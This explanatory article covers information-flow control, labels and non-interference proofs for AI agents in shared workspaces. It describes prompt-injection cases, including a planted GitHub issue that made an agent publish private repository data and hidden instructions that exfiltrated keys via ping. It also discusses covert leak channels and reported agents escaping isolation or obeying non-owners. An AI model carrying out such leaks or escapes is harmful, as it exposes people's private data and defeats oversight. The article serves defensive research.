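# Information-flow control and non-interference in multi-agent platforms that hold private data

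## Private data in shared AI workspaces

Information-flow control (IFC) restricts where data, and anything derived from it, may go, whereas access control restricts only who may open the original. The difference matters for AI agents because people now let them into workspaces shared with others. For example, OpenAI's Dots, a line of always-on agents, can join Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to the Associated Press story *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). An agent in a shared workspace may hold mail and documents that only some members are allowed to see, and it can repeat their content to the others. IFC tries to prevent this with rules that apply regardless of what the agent's language model produces.

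### Agents, principals and compartments

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and calls tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the outcome and starting again. The model does the planning. The software around it, which the framework calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes back into input. When an agent sends an email, for example, the model only produces text and the harness sends the message. Ordinary program code can therefore block an action after the model requests it and before the harness carries it out.

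A model's context is the text it uses to produce its next output, including the user's request, standing instructions, earlier messages and the results of tool calls. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. OpenClaw adds several files of instructions and user details to the context on every turn. The agent can edit those files, so a remark one person makes on Monday may be in the context when someone else asks a question on Friday.

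Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes the company's IFC prototypes, uses an example with three colleagues, Alex, Priya and Marco. Priya has emailed Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who is curious about the sales but has no right to see them early, has also emailed Alex. In our extension of the example, each colleague has an agent, and the agents share a team channel and a memory where any of them can save notes and look them up later.

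| Data | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Priya's sales preview | Alex, Priya |
| Marco's email to Alex | Alex, Marco |
| Team channel | Alex, Priya, Marco |
| The agents' shared memory | Alex, Priya, Marco |

Alex, Priya and Marco are principals, which are people or organisations that have their own rights to read or write data and may have agents act for them. Each row of the table is a compartment, meaning a body of data and the set of principals who may read it. The channel and the memory are also shared spaces, since agents of more than one principal read or write them. Alex's agent works for Alex but holds things that Priya wrote. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent that reads your inbox also reads what friends and family sent you, whether or not they agreed to it.

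Data enters the tracked system at a source, such as Alex's inbox, and leaves it or becomes visible to others at a sink, such as an outgoing email or a post in the channel. The shared memory is both a source and a sink. Sinks are easy to miss. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack in which someone hid instructions in a code file, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, followed them. It read secret keys and passed them to `ping`, a harmless-looking network command that ran without human approval. Before `ping` contacts a machine, it looks up the machine's name on the internet, and the keys were sent out as part of that name.

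### Why access control is not enough

Alex tells the agent to deal with the unanswered email. The agent opens messages from Priya and Marco, and each time the mail server checks that Alex's agent may read Alex's inbox. When the agent replies to Marco, the server checks that it may send mail in Alex's name. All the checks correctly pass, but the reply mentions that sales are down, which the agent read in Priya's message and Marco was not supposed to know. The rule that protects Priya's message would have stopped Marco from opening it, but he never tried to.

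Information can also reach Marco through the shared memory, without anyone writing to him. Suppose Alex's agent saves the note "weak quarter, hold off on hiring" for its own use. A week later, Marco asks his agent about hiring, and it searches the memory and finds the note. The note contains no figures and no phrases from Priya's email, so a filter that looks for copied text would let it through.

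We can state the missing check exactly. Write readers(x) for the set of principals who may read x. Moving data from a source s to a sink t keeps it confidential when

readers(t) ⊆ readers(s),

that is, when nobody can see the copy who could not already see the original. For the reply to Marco, readers(s) is {Alex, Priya} and readers(t) is {Alex, Marco}, so the condition fails because of Marco. Access control never compares the two sets. It asks whether the agent may read s and, separately, whether it may write to t. An agent with ten sources and ten sinks therefore has a hundred possible routes for data, and the permissions leave all of them open.

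Tighter permissions are of limited help because the agent needs access to Priya's email to answer Priya and permission to write to Marco to answer Marco. Both jobs are legitimate, and the problem arises only because the agent does them in the same context. Revoking a permission does not help once the agent has read the data.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies eleven attacks on real agent products. It counts all eleven as failures of information flow, but only about half as cases of an agent with more privilege than it needed. The researchers chose and classified the attacks themselves, so the proportions don't show how often each failure happens in practice. Still, by their classification, several of the attacks did not involve a violation of least privilege, the standard advice to give a program only the permissions its task requires.

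### Four causes of a leak

Private data can leak because the model makes a mistake, an outsider plants instructions, a curious user asks questions, or the platform has a fault.

The reply to Marco was a mistake, not an attack. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, had a similar experience in the autumn of 2026, when he let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Grantham-Philips reported, Muse had accepted an offer and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about it. He traced the disclosure to the "always allow" permissions he had granted when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which held his pickup address. He had assumed the agent would still check with him first.

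It is debatable whether the model got this wrong. A buyer collecting a keyboard needs an address, and Muse had permission to use it. But Robb had not decided to release the address to this buyer at this time, and a blanket permission had replaced that decision.

Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. A much-discussed demonstration is Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). GitHub is a site where programmers keep code in public or private repositories, and its MCP server lets agents work there through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. The attack ran as follows:

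1. The researchers created a test user with a public repository, which held a Pacman game, and several private ones.
2. They filed an issue on the public repository. An issue is a bug report or request, and anyone may post one. Theirs complained that the project's author deserved more recognition, and it asked for a section about the author based on all of the author's repositories.
3. The test user asked Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the open issues.
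4. The agent read the planted issue, fetched the private repositories and wrote what it found into a proposed change to the public one, where anybody could read it. The text included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The victim was a dummy account, so this shows that the attack works, but not how many people it has harmed. The server code had no bug and the tools were genuine, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem alone. The desktop application asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers observed that many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop looking, much as Robb had done.

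In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a post on the same attack, the programmer Willison calls the combination that makes it possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The attack fails if any one of these is missing. Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, which prevents the attack but also blocks a good deal of legitimate work across repositories. Microsoft's prototype has a narrower rule. It stops the agent from posting publicly once the agent's context contains both private data and untrusted text, and it doesn't restrict the agent when the repositories in the task are all public or all private.

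Marco doesn't need to hide instructions in a document, because he can ask Alex's agent directly. The agent is in the channel and answers colleagues, and "should I be worried about this quarter?" is a natural question. Shapira and colleagues created roughly this situation. They gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and access to shared servers on Discord, a group-chat service, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. The agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners and disclosed sensitive information. One agent had no tool for deleting an email it was supposed to keep confidential, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the secret was gone.

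The study was exploratory and reports individual cases rather than rates. Some of the attempts it records failed, including an injection broadcast to the agents and some social engineering. But persistence may help an attacker. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, ran thousands of agents on a simulated social platform for a simulated month and found more privacy violations in multi-turn social exchanges than in single-turn tests. An agent that keeps a secret when Marco first asks may reveal it on his fifth try, and a test that asks only once about each secret would miss this.

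A platform fault can expose data even if the model behaves perfectly. Meta's Muse agent let users share a chat by web link. Each link consisted of the chat's title and a random string, so in principle only people who had received the link could find the page. But opening a link left its full address in a lookup dataset that outsiders could search. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the security firm Claroc used such data to reach pages from more than 6,800 links, including loan applications and bank transactions. Meta turned the feature off. Checks on the agent's tool calls would not have caught the leak, because it happened after the user had shared the page and came from how the platform built its addresses.

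### What the defender trusts

A model's mistake, an attacker's injection and a persuasive colleague can all affect what the model outputs, just before the harness acts on it. Microsoft's resulting rule of thumb is to assume that a model's error or an attacker's injection can cause anything a user's request could. A defence that checks the output at that point does not need to identify which of the three influenced it.

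Information-flow control relies on some trusted parts. In the usual threat model (a statement of what an attacker can do and what the defender takes for granted), these are the platform's own code, the tool implementations, and the store of labels, which are tags on data that record who may read it. Model output and all outside text are untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines the trusted parts more narrowly, as the operating system, the isolation between programs, the policy, and the "reference monitor", which allows or refuses each action. It excludes tools, except for any components that enforcement depends on.

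I think the stricter view correctly describes what can go wrong, but the two views differ less in practice than they appear to. In Microsoft's design, the tools supply many of the labels, so if a mail tool marked Priya's preview as readable by everyone, no later check would protect it. Both views therefore require trusting at least the part of each tool that assigns labels.

The model may also attack the monitor itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A monitor must withstand such attacks and check every action that matters. Even then, it enforces only the policy it is given. If Alex's employer accidentally lists Marco among the readers of the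 sales preview, the monitor will let him read it.

All of this assumes that someone controls the whole platform. Alex, Priya and Marco have one employer, which can put the same monitor in front of all three agents. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance. They contrast it with federated governance, where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and with open environments that have no central authority. If Marco worked for a supplier and brought his own agent, Alex's employer could check what reached that agent, but not what the agent did afterwards.

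The last part of the threat model is the observer, Marco. He can see the channel, the shared memory, any email sent to him and agents' answers to his questions. He can also rephrase a question and compare the answers. He cannot see the context of Alex's agent or its calls to private tools, but he can notice that a reply took unusually long or that the agent refused one question and answered another. Non-interference, the strictest goal in the field, requires that nothing Marco can see would change if Priya's figures were different.

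A defence against Marco, and against the outsider with the planted issue, starts by labelling data at its source. The labels carry over to anything the agent makes from the data. Before the agent acts, a check outside the model compares the labels with the readers of each sink. Isolation keeps some data out of the agent's context entirely. People still have to share information, so the defence also needs rules for releasing data on purpose, ways to clean a text before it goes out, and a way to measure how much an allowed answer reveals.

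## What non-interference requires and how it is proved

Non-interference holds when changing secret inputs changes nothing an unauthorised observer can see. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the idea in 1982. Their definition compares any history of users' actions with a replay that omits the actions of the users who hold secrets. If the other users always see the same thing in both, the secret holders do not interfere with them.

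Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 definition, spells out the machine behind it. The machine has a state, users issue commands that change the state, and each user sees an output that depends on it. Write out(w, u) for what user u sees after a sequence of commands w, and w∖G for the same sequence without the commands of group G. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ when

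out(w, u) = out(w∖G, u)

for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

In the running example, let G be Priya and G′ be Marco, and treat the agents as part of the machine, so that only people issue commands. Priya emails Alex the sales preview. Marco then asks in the channel whether he should worry about the quarter, and Alex's agent tells him it looks weak. If we delete Priya's email and replay the commands, Marco asks the same question, but the agent has no preview and answers that it has no figures. The two outputs differ, so the system violates non-interference.

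An agent that answered "I can't discuss the figures" would also fail, because without Priya's email it would have had no figures to withhold. The 1982 definition requires the system to hide even the fact that Priya did something.

The slides also list the definition's assumptions: the machine starts with no sensitive information, information enters only through commands, and users learn things only through their outputs. If the preview was already in Alex's inbox when the machine started, no command put it there, so there is none to delete and the definition does not protect the preview.

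### Comparing two runs

Most later work compares two runs instead. Write s ~ s′ when Marco cannot tell the starting points s and s′ apart, which means that everything he may read and everything he types is the same in both. For a deterministic system, non-interference towards Marco is then

s ~ s′ ⟹ run(s) ~ run(s′).

If two initial states look the same to Marco, the final states they lead to must also look the same to him. This version of non-interference covers secrets present from the beginning and lets whoever writes the policy decide what counts as secret. The table shows how three possible versions of Alex's agent would answer Marco.

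| Version of the agent | Sales down 12% | Sales up 8% | No preview yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | "It looks weak" | "It looks strong" | "I have no figures" |
| Discreet | "I can't discuss the figures" | "I can't discuss the figures" | "I have no figures" |
| Uniform | "Please ask Priya" | "Please ask Priya" | "Please ask Priya" |

Anyone proving non-interference must first decide which starts Marco should be unable to tell apart. If only the figures are secret, the comparison covers the two starts with a preview, and the discreet agent passes. If the existence of the preview is also secret, the comparison includes the third start as well, and only the uniform agent passes. The candid agent fails under any sensible policy.

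The same comparison catches the note in the shared memory, "weak quarter, hold off on hiring", which a filter for copied text would miss. Marco can read the shared memory, and the note would have been different or missing if sales had risen.

### Why no single log can show a violation

The same log can come from a safe system or a leaky one. If a complete log shows Alex's agent telling Marco that the quarter looks weak, that might be a leak. But if the agent gives this answer whatever the figures are, Marco learns nothing from it. A log that contains only "Please ask Priya" looks harmless, but if the agent uses that phrase only after bad results, the phrase reveals that the results were bad.

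In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call the record of one execution a trace. Many security rules are trace properties, meaning that a system satisfies them if each of its traces passes when judged alone. Their examples include access control and the rule that a program may not write to the network after it has read a file. Non-interference is a property of the whole set of traces, which they call a hyperproperty, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system can produce.

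Every information-flow policy that Clarkson and Schneider examined is a hyperproperty. They did not prove this for all information-flow policies, because the term has no agreed formal definition.

If Marco's inputs are the same in two logs of a deterministic system but his outputs differ, the system has leaked. Showing that the system is safe requires a proof about all possible pairs of logs, because however many pairs match, the next might differ.

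### How proofs handle pairs of runs

One technique, self-composition, turns the question about two runs into a question about one. Take a program P, make a copy P′ in which every variable has a new name, and run the two one after the other as a single program. Here is a small P that an agent might use to write a note for the shared memory, where `target` is public and `sales` is secret:

```
if sales < target:
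    note = "hold off on hiring"
else:
    note = "go ahead with hiring"
```

The copy uses `sales′`, `target′` and `note′`. Proving non-interference means showing that if `target = target′` at the start, then `note = note′` at the end, whatever the values of `sales` and `sales′`. Ordinary program-verification tools can check this. Here they would find a counterexample, such as `sales = 90` and `sales′ = 110` with both targets at 100.

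Clarkson and Schneider proved more generally that if at most k partial traces are always enough to expose a violation of a policy, then a system satisfies the policy exactly when k copies of it, running side by side, satisfy some ordinary safety property. The two-run form of non-interference needs k = 2, but some policies need more. For example, if a system splits a secret into five shares and must never output all five across its runs, exposing a violation may take five runs. The technique does not cover every information-flow policy, in particular those that only require the set of *possible* outputs to be the same. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* later extended self-composition to a larger class of policies, using tools that already check high-level designs of industrial systems.

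Specialised logics are another route. Standard temporal logics, which describe how a system behaves over time, can refer to only one run at a time. Micinski, Rabe and Sánchez (2014) describe HyperLTL, which can refer to several at once. Finkbeiner and Seidl (2017) build on it in *Verifying Security Policies in Multi-agent Workflows with Loops* to check systems with any number of human participants. Their main example is software for running a scientific conference, where a committee member with a conflict of interest must not learn about a paper's reviews until the results are out. On a simple system of this kind, their tool found an attack in which two committee members conspire. Such a leak could happen if a member who may read one paper's reviews repeats them in another paper's discussion, which the conflicted member can see.

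This is close to the situation of Alex, Priya and Marco, whose agents can also pass information on. Finkbeiner and Seidl showed that, for a natural class of workflows, an algorithm can always decide whether a given number of participants can conspire to leak a secret if everyone else stays silent. No algorithm can decide this in general when the number of conspirators is unlimited.

The best-known proof for a real system concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2013 its developers published a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code enforces a form of non-interference between the programs it separates. They assumed the compiler and hardware work correctly and did not cover timing leaks. So such proofs are feasible for code that people use, provided the code is small and fixed.

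A proof can treat a language model as an unknown function from contexts to replies, even though the model is large and unreadable. If the context is the same in both runs, a deterministic model gives the same reply in both. If a secret makes the contexts differ, the proof has to show that nothing derived from the reply reaches Marco.

### When the model samples its output

Most deployed models pick their words partly at random, so two runs of a safe agent can differ by chance. Comparing single runs therefore can't show whether an agent leaks private data.

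Comparing the sets of possible replies is too weak a test of non-interference. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, with no rule for which of the three it picks. The set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is, but an implementation could output the secret bit every time. Agents can also leak information through how often they give each reply. If Alex's agent answers "Please ask Priya" nine times in ten after a bad quarter and one time in ten after a good one, the set of possible replies is the same in both cases, but Marco still learns a lot from a single reply.

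Probabilistic non-interference therefore compares distributions. Let μ give the probability of each thing Marco might see when the system starts from s, and let ν do the same for s′. The property requires that μ = ν whenever s ~ s′.

Some runs also produce no result, because the program loops forever or a monitor stops it. The probabilities in μ then add up to less than 1, so μ is a *subdistribution*, and the missing probability, written div(μ), is the probability of no result. Requiring μ = ν would mean that a secret may never affect whether a run finishes. This is hard to guarantee when the monitor stops runs because of what they are about to do with a secret. Most work in the field accepts a weaker property, termination-insensitive non-interference, in which a secret may affect whether a run finishes but nothing else.

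It was not obvious how to combine this with probabilities. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, first tried comparing only the runs that finish, and report that this was the wrong definition. They settled on *compatibility*. Two subdistributions are compatible when a third one, ω, gives every outcome at least as much probability as either of them does, while its total stays at or below 1:

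μ ⌣ ν when there is an ω with μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

Intuitively, two subdistributions μ and ν are compatible if they could have come from the same behaviour ω, with some runs cut short. Termination-insensitive probabilistic non-interference (TIPNI) requires starting states that look alike to the observer to lead to compatible subdistributions.

Suppose Alex's agent would answer Marco's question with "Please ask Priya" 60% of the time and "I'm not sure" 40% of the time, whatever the sales figures are. A monitor then stops some runs, and the figures determine which ones.

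| What Marco sees | Sales down (μ) | Sales up (ν) | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please ask Priya" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| "I'm not sure" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| No result | 0.10 | 0.10 | |

The last column is the smallest possible ω. It adds up to 1, so μ and ν are compatible. Among finished runs only, "Please ask Priya" has a share of 67% in one case and 56% in the other. A definition based on those shares would reject the system, although its only secret-dependent behaviour is to stop some runs.

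How much can Marco learn from what he sees? A standard measure is the statistical distance, half the sum of the differences between the two columns:

Δ(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|.

In the table this is ½(0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. Garby and colleagues proved that for compatible subdistributions

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2,

so the distance is at most the average probability of getting no result. In the table that average is also 0.10, so the bound is exact. One can see why it holds from the identity max(a, b) = ½(a + b + |a − b|). Adding this up over all outcomes, the total of the last column equals the average of the two column totals plus Δ. Compatibility keeps it at or below 1, and rearranging gives the bound. If every run finishes, the distance must be zero and TIPNI becomes exact equality of distributions.

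The distance does not count the agent's silence. Suppose the agent always answers when sales are up and never answers when they are down. The bound is then 0.5, and TIPNI permits this behavior, but if Marco notices that the agent hasn't answered, he knows for certain that sales are down.

### What the LLMbda theorem covers

Garby and colleagues developed TIPNI for LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. A program in it can send a message to a model, receive a sampled reply, clear the conversation, or fork it, working in a temporary copy before returning to the original. The reply may be code, which then runs. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation. When a program branches on a secret, everything that happens inside the branch also counts as secret.

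Two starting states look alike to an observer if they differ only in values whose labels hide them from the observer. The theorem is that TIPNI holds for every observer and every program in the language, including programs that run code the model has just written. Earlier proofs for agents covered a particular control loop, such as one that alternates between asking the model and calling a tool.

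The proof uses a modified way of running programs, which skips any part of the computation as soon as its label goes above what the observer may see, and puts an empty value in its place. For Marco, it would skip everything computed from Priya's preview. Three facts then do the work:

1. The skipping version gives every outcome Marco can see at least as much probability as the real program does, since skipped work can no longer get stuck.
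2. It behaves identically from any two starts that look alike to Marco, because it never uses the parts that differ.
3. Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

So the skipping version supplies the ω that compatibility needs. The full definition has 76 rules, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the argument using only its standard axioms.

The Lean work also covers the interpreter, the program that runs LLMbda agents and calls the model. A separate theorem shows that the interpreter's results follow the distribution given by the mathematical definition. This closes a common gap between the design people prove things about and the code they run.

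The theorem holds even if the model's replies are wrong or fully under an attacker's control. But the proof that the interpreter matches the definition assumes that each reply depends only on the current conversation and fresh randomness. If the model's provider kept a memory across conversations, a secret from a forked conversation could appear in another, and the proof would not apply to the system. The proof also does not cover the network call to the model. Garby and colleagues also note that their formal model places all data sources inside the program, whereas real tools are outside it, and that somebody has to label the sources correctly and put checks at the sinks.

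The theorem also compares only final results, but posts in a shared channel appear while an agent is still working. A program could post 1, 2, 3 and so on, check each number against Priya's sales figure after posting it, and hang if they match. The run never finishes, so the theorem has no final result to compare, but Marco can watch the posts arrive and read the figure off the last one. A platform that releases messages during a run must therefore either hold them back until the run ends or rely on a stronger theorem.

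### Explicit secrecy and the dispute over strength

Some researchers don't think agents should aim for non-interference. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design for the part of an agent that decides what to do next. According to the paper, the design's label-tracking loop enforces a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which prevents secrets from being copied directly but doesn't prevent an observer from inferring information about them from the agent's choice of actions.

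To define it, take a run that starts from data d₁, and let g be the combined effect on the data of the exact actions in that run. Write d₁ =ʟ d₂ when the public parts of d₁ and d₂ are the same. Explicit secrecy requires

d₁ =ʟ d₂ ⟹ g(d₁) =ʟ g(d₂).

Costa and colleagues' definition uses the same g on both sides, so it checks that the same actions applied to different secrets give the same public result. Under non-interference, the agent may choose different actions when the secrets differ. If it would take actions with effect h from d₂, the requirement is g(d₁) =ʟ h(d₂). Costa and colleagues also assume a deterministic model, so their definition does not cover sampling.

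Suppose Alex tells the agent to cancel Friday's team lunch if the preview shows a shortfall. If it does, the agent posts a stock cancellation notice that anyone may read. Otherwise it posts nothing. The run satisfies explicit secrecy because the action of posting the notice puts the same words in the channel whatever the sales were. It violates non-interference because whether the notice appears at all depends on the sales. If Marco knows about Alex's instruction, he can infer the shortfall from the notice.

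FIDES would stop some leaks of this kind in practice, because text the model writes after reading the preview inherits the preview's label. But Costa and colleagues' example confidentiality policy checks only the labels of what the agent sends, not the label of the decision to send it. The policy would therefore allow the agent to retrieve a public text from storage and post it because of a secret.

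They argue that full non-interference would be too restrictive in practice, since it would amount to banning any tool call that may write public data after any call that may have read secret data. After opening Priya's email, for example, Alex's agent could not post anything in the channel. They also point out that the weaker property, explicit secrecy, has already been used in web browsers and in TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones.

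For an agent with a single context, this is about right. Once the preview is in the context, any later action might depend on it, so a proof has to assume that it does. LLMbda weakens the argument because a program can read the preview in a forked conversation and get back a labelled summary, while the main conversation stays public. Alex's agent could then send the summary to Alex and answer Marco from the main conversation. Non-interference forbids public actions that *depend* on secrets, and with separate conversations, far fewer public actions depend on secrets than come after reading them.

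Non-interference still forbids the lunch notice, however the conversations are arranged, because Alex has asked for a public action that depends on a secret. Somebody with the right to release that one fact would have to do so deliberately, which is called declassification.

Costa and colleagues say that an agent's choices leak only limited information. This seems fair for an agent that makes a few tool calls, but Garby and colleagues object that agents that write and run code can make such leaks efficient. An agent with ten stock emoji could assign one to each digit and reveal Priya's six-digit sales figure in six posts. Explicit secrecy permits all six because the content of each post is public. An attacker who can inject instructions would look for this kind of gap. Explicit secrecy is therefore a reasonable goal for preventing careless copying, but a poor one where hostile text may end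 up steering the agent's code.

### Leaks from the branch that does not run

The lunch notice is an implicit flow, a leak through a choice that depends on a secret. One remedy is to treat everything inside a secret-dependent branch as secret. CaMeL, an earlier defence, does this. In CaMeL, a model writes a program and an interpreter tracks the labels of the program's data. If the program tests a secret and sends an email inside the branch, CaMeL blocks the email.

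But Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL still misses some implicit flows. Their example goes back to J. S. Fenton in 1974. In this version of it for the running example, only `sales` is secret at the start:

```
quiet = True
warn = True
if sales < target: quiet = False
if quiet: warn = False
if warn: post("Friday's lunch is cancelled")
```

A runtime monitor raises a variable's label when the program assigns to it inside a branch that depends on secret data. The table shows the two possible runs.

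| Step | Shortfall | No shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| After the test on `sales` | `quiet` is False and secret | `quiet` is True and public |
| After the test on `quiet` | `warn` is True and public | `warn` is False and public |
| Last line | Posts the notice | Posts nothing |

If there is a shortfall, the monitor correctly marks `quiet` as secret, so the next line branches on a secret. But the branch is not taken, so the assignment to `warn` never runs and the monitor never raises the label of `warn`. If there is no shortfall, `quiet` is unchanged and still public, so the assignment to `warn` is public as well. In both cases `warn` ends up equal to the secret but labelled public, so the monitor allows the last line to run.

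The leak comes from an assignment that would have happened in the other run, and a monitor that tracks only one run has no record of it. One could analyse both branches in advance and raise the label of every variable that either might change, but this is difficult for agents, which write much of their code while they run.

LLMbda uses a stricter rule from earlier research, which stops a program that tries to change public state inside a secret branch. In the example, if there were a shortfall, the rule would stop the run at the third line, when it tries to change `quiet`. Without a shortfall, the program finishes and posts nothing, so the channel looks the same in both cases. In LLMbda, the state at risk is the conversation. Garby and colleagues tried a program that sends the model an extra message only if a secret is true, and the interpreter halted it with an error.

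Anyone who can tell whether the program finished can see the halt, which reveals up to one bit. Termination-insensitive definitions allow this leak, but it adds up if something keeps restarting the program. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop whose information flow nobody tracks. An attacker could make each attempt fail or succeed depending on whether sales are above some threshold, then adjust the threshold for the next attempt. Ten attempts would pick out one figure among 1,024.

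Garby and colleagues put their agent's retry loop inside LLMbda, where the labels apply to it. The agent tests its code on made-up data until the code works, and only then runs it on the real data, so failures during testing cannot depend on anyone's secrets. But their theorem covers one run of the interpreter at a time, and an operator who wrapped the interpreter in an ordinary restart script would reintroduce the leak.

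## Labels that record who may read each piece of data

The LLMbda theorem assumes that every piece of data has a label and the interpreter can work out the label of anything a program makes from it. A label can be a level, such as "public" or "secret", or a list of people. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) set out the rules for such labels, and agent systems still use them.

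### The order of labels and the join

Write A ⊑ B when data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. Denning derives the properties of this relation from what programs can do:

- A ⊑ A, since copying a value onto itself reveals nothing.
- If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C. Otherwise a program could get around a ban on moving data from A to C by going through B.
- If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ A, then A = B. Data could move freely between the two labels, so there would be no reason to have both.

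A monitor can therefore check an agent's steps one at a time. If every step obeys the order, so does the whole sequence.

The join, written A ⊔ B, is the label of anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B. It must be at least as strict as each input's label, so A ⊑ A ⊔ B and B ⊑ A ⊔ B. Otherwise, a program might be allowed to publish the sum of Priya's sales figure and Marco's headcount, but not the sales figure alone. It could then set the headcount to zero and publish the sales figure. Some results are harmless, such as an average over thousands of people, but even then only declassification can loosen the label.

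The join should also be no stricter than it needs to be. If A ⊑ C and B ⊑ C, then A ⊔ B ⊑ C, because a program could copy both inputs to C and combine them there. It follows that

A₁ ⊔ … ⊔ Aₙ ⊑ B exactly when Aᵢ ⊑ B for every i.

An agent that has read fifty messages needs only one label for its context, so one comparison with the sink replaces fifty. Denning showed that a finite set of labels that has these properties and includes a loosest label forms a lattice, an order in which any two labels have a join and a greatest lower bound, though agent systems mostly use only the join.

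### The two emails

When labels are sets of readers, a stricter label contains fewer readers. A ⊑ B therefore means B ⊆ A, which is the condition readers(t) ⊆ readers(s) from the first section. The join of two labels is their intersection. The least strict label contains everyone, and the strictest is the empty set.

Alex's agent reads Priya's email, with readers {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's, with readers {Alex, Marco}. It then writes a summary. As Microsoft calculates, the summary's label is

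{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

A reply to Marco has the readers {Alex, Marco}. Marco is not in the summary's label, {Alex}, so the agent may not send him the summary on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, and the reply could go out. The table gives the results for the summary's other possible destinations.

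| Destination and its readers | Marco not copied: {Alex} | Marco copied: {Alex, Marco} |
|---|---|---|
| Alex's own notes: {Alex} | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reply to Marco: {Alex, Marco} | Blocked | Allowed |
| Reply to Priya: {Alex, Priya} | Blocked | Blocked |
| Team channel: {Alex, Priya, Marco} | Blocked | Blocked |

The agent is not allowed to send Priya the summary in either case, because the summary might repeat something from Marco's email, which she never received. The agent is allowed to reply to Marco if it does so before opening Priya's email, because its context label is then still {Alex, Marco}.

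Some older systems gave each program a fixed label instead. Under the Bell–LaPadula model of 1973, designed for military computers, a process may read only data at or below its clearance and write only to places at or above it. If the labels are reader sets, Alex's agent would need a clearance of {Alex} or stricter to read both emails, so it could never write to anyone but Alex. Agent designs usually start with a loose context label and tighten it as the agent reads, which Denning calls dynamic binding.

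### Integrity labels

Integrity labels record who may have influenced the data. Costa and colleagues use the set of possible writers, for which the join is the union. If Priya could have written one email and Marco the other, either of them could have influenced the summary:

{Priya} ∪ {Marco} = {Priya, Marco}.

Each additional input can only expand the set of possible writers and shrink the set of permitted readers. Biba's model reverses the rules of Bell–LaPadula, which dates from the same decade. Under Biba's model, a process may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to places more trustworthy than itself.

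Many agent systems reduce integrity to two values, trusted and untrusted, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. They pair this label with a confidentiality label and compare or join each half separately. In the GitHub attack, the planted issue is (untrusted, public) and a file from the victim's private repository is (trusted, private). Neither label is stricter than the other. Their join is (untrusted, private), the strictest of the four possible pairs and the one for which Microsoft's rule blocks public posts.

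### Labels with several owners

The label {Alex} on the summary doesn't show who could give permission to send it to Marco. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, addressed this for people who share data but don't trust one another. In their model, a label is a set of policies, each with an owner and the readers that owner allows. The summary's label would be

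{Priya: Alex, Priya; Marco: Alex, Marco}.

The join keeps the policies of all the inputs. Only someone on every owner's list may read the data, so the set of readers is still {Alex}. But now Priya can add Marco to her own policy, which makes the summary readable by Alex and Marco. She can't change Marco's policy, so she still can't read the summary herself. *A Theory of Information-Flow Labels* explains that ownership concerns who may change a policy by declassification, not who may use the data. The discussion of controlled release covers when an owner *should* relax a policy.

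This suits a platform that several organisations share. If Marco works for a supplier, the supplier can set the policy on his data and Alex's employer can set the policy on Priya's, without needing a common administrator. A text that draws on both people's data keeps both sets of restrictions.

They still need to agree on who "Marco" is. Unless the supplier's platform enforces the labels, Alex's employer should treat anything it sends to Marco's agent as readable by anyone the supplier might show it to.

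### Where labels come from

Most workplace data already has a list of readers. An email has a sender and recipients, a document has sharing settings and a channel has members, so a tool can often copy the list when it fetches the data.

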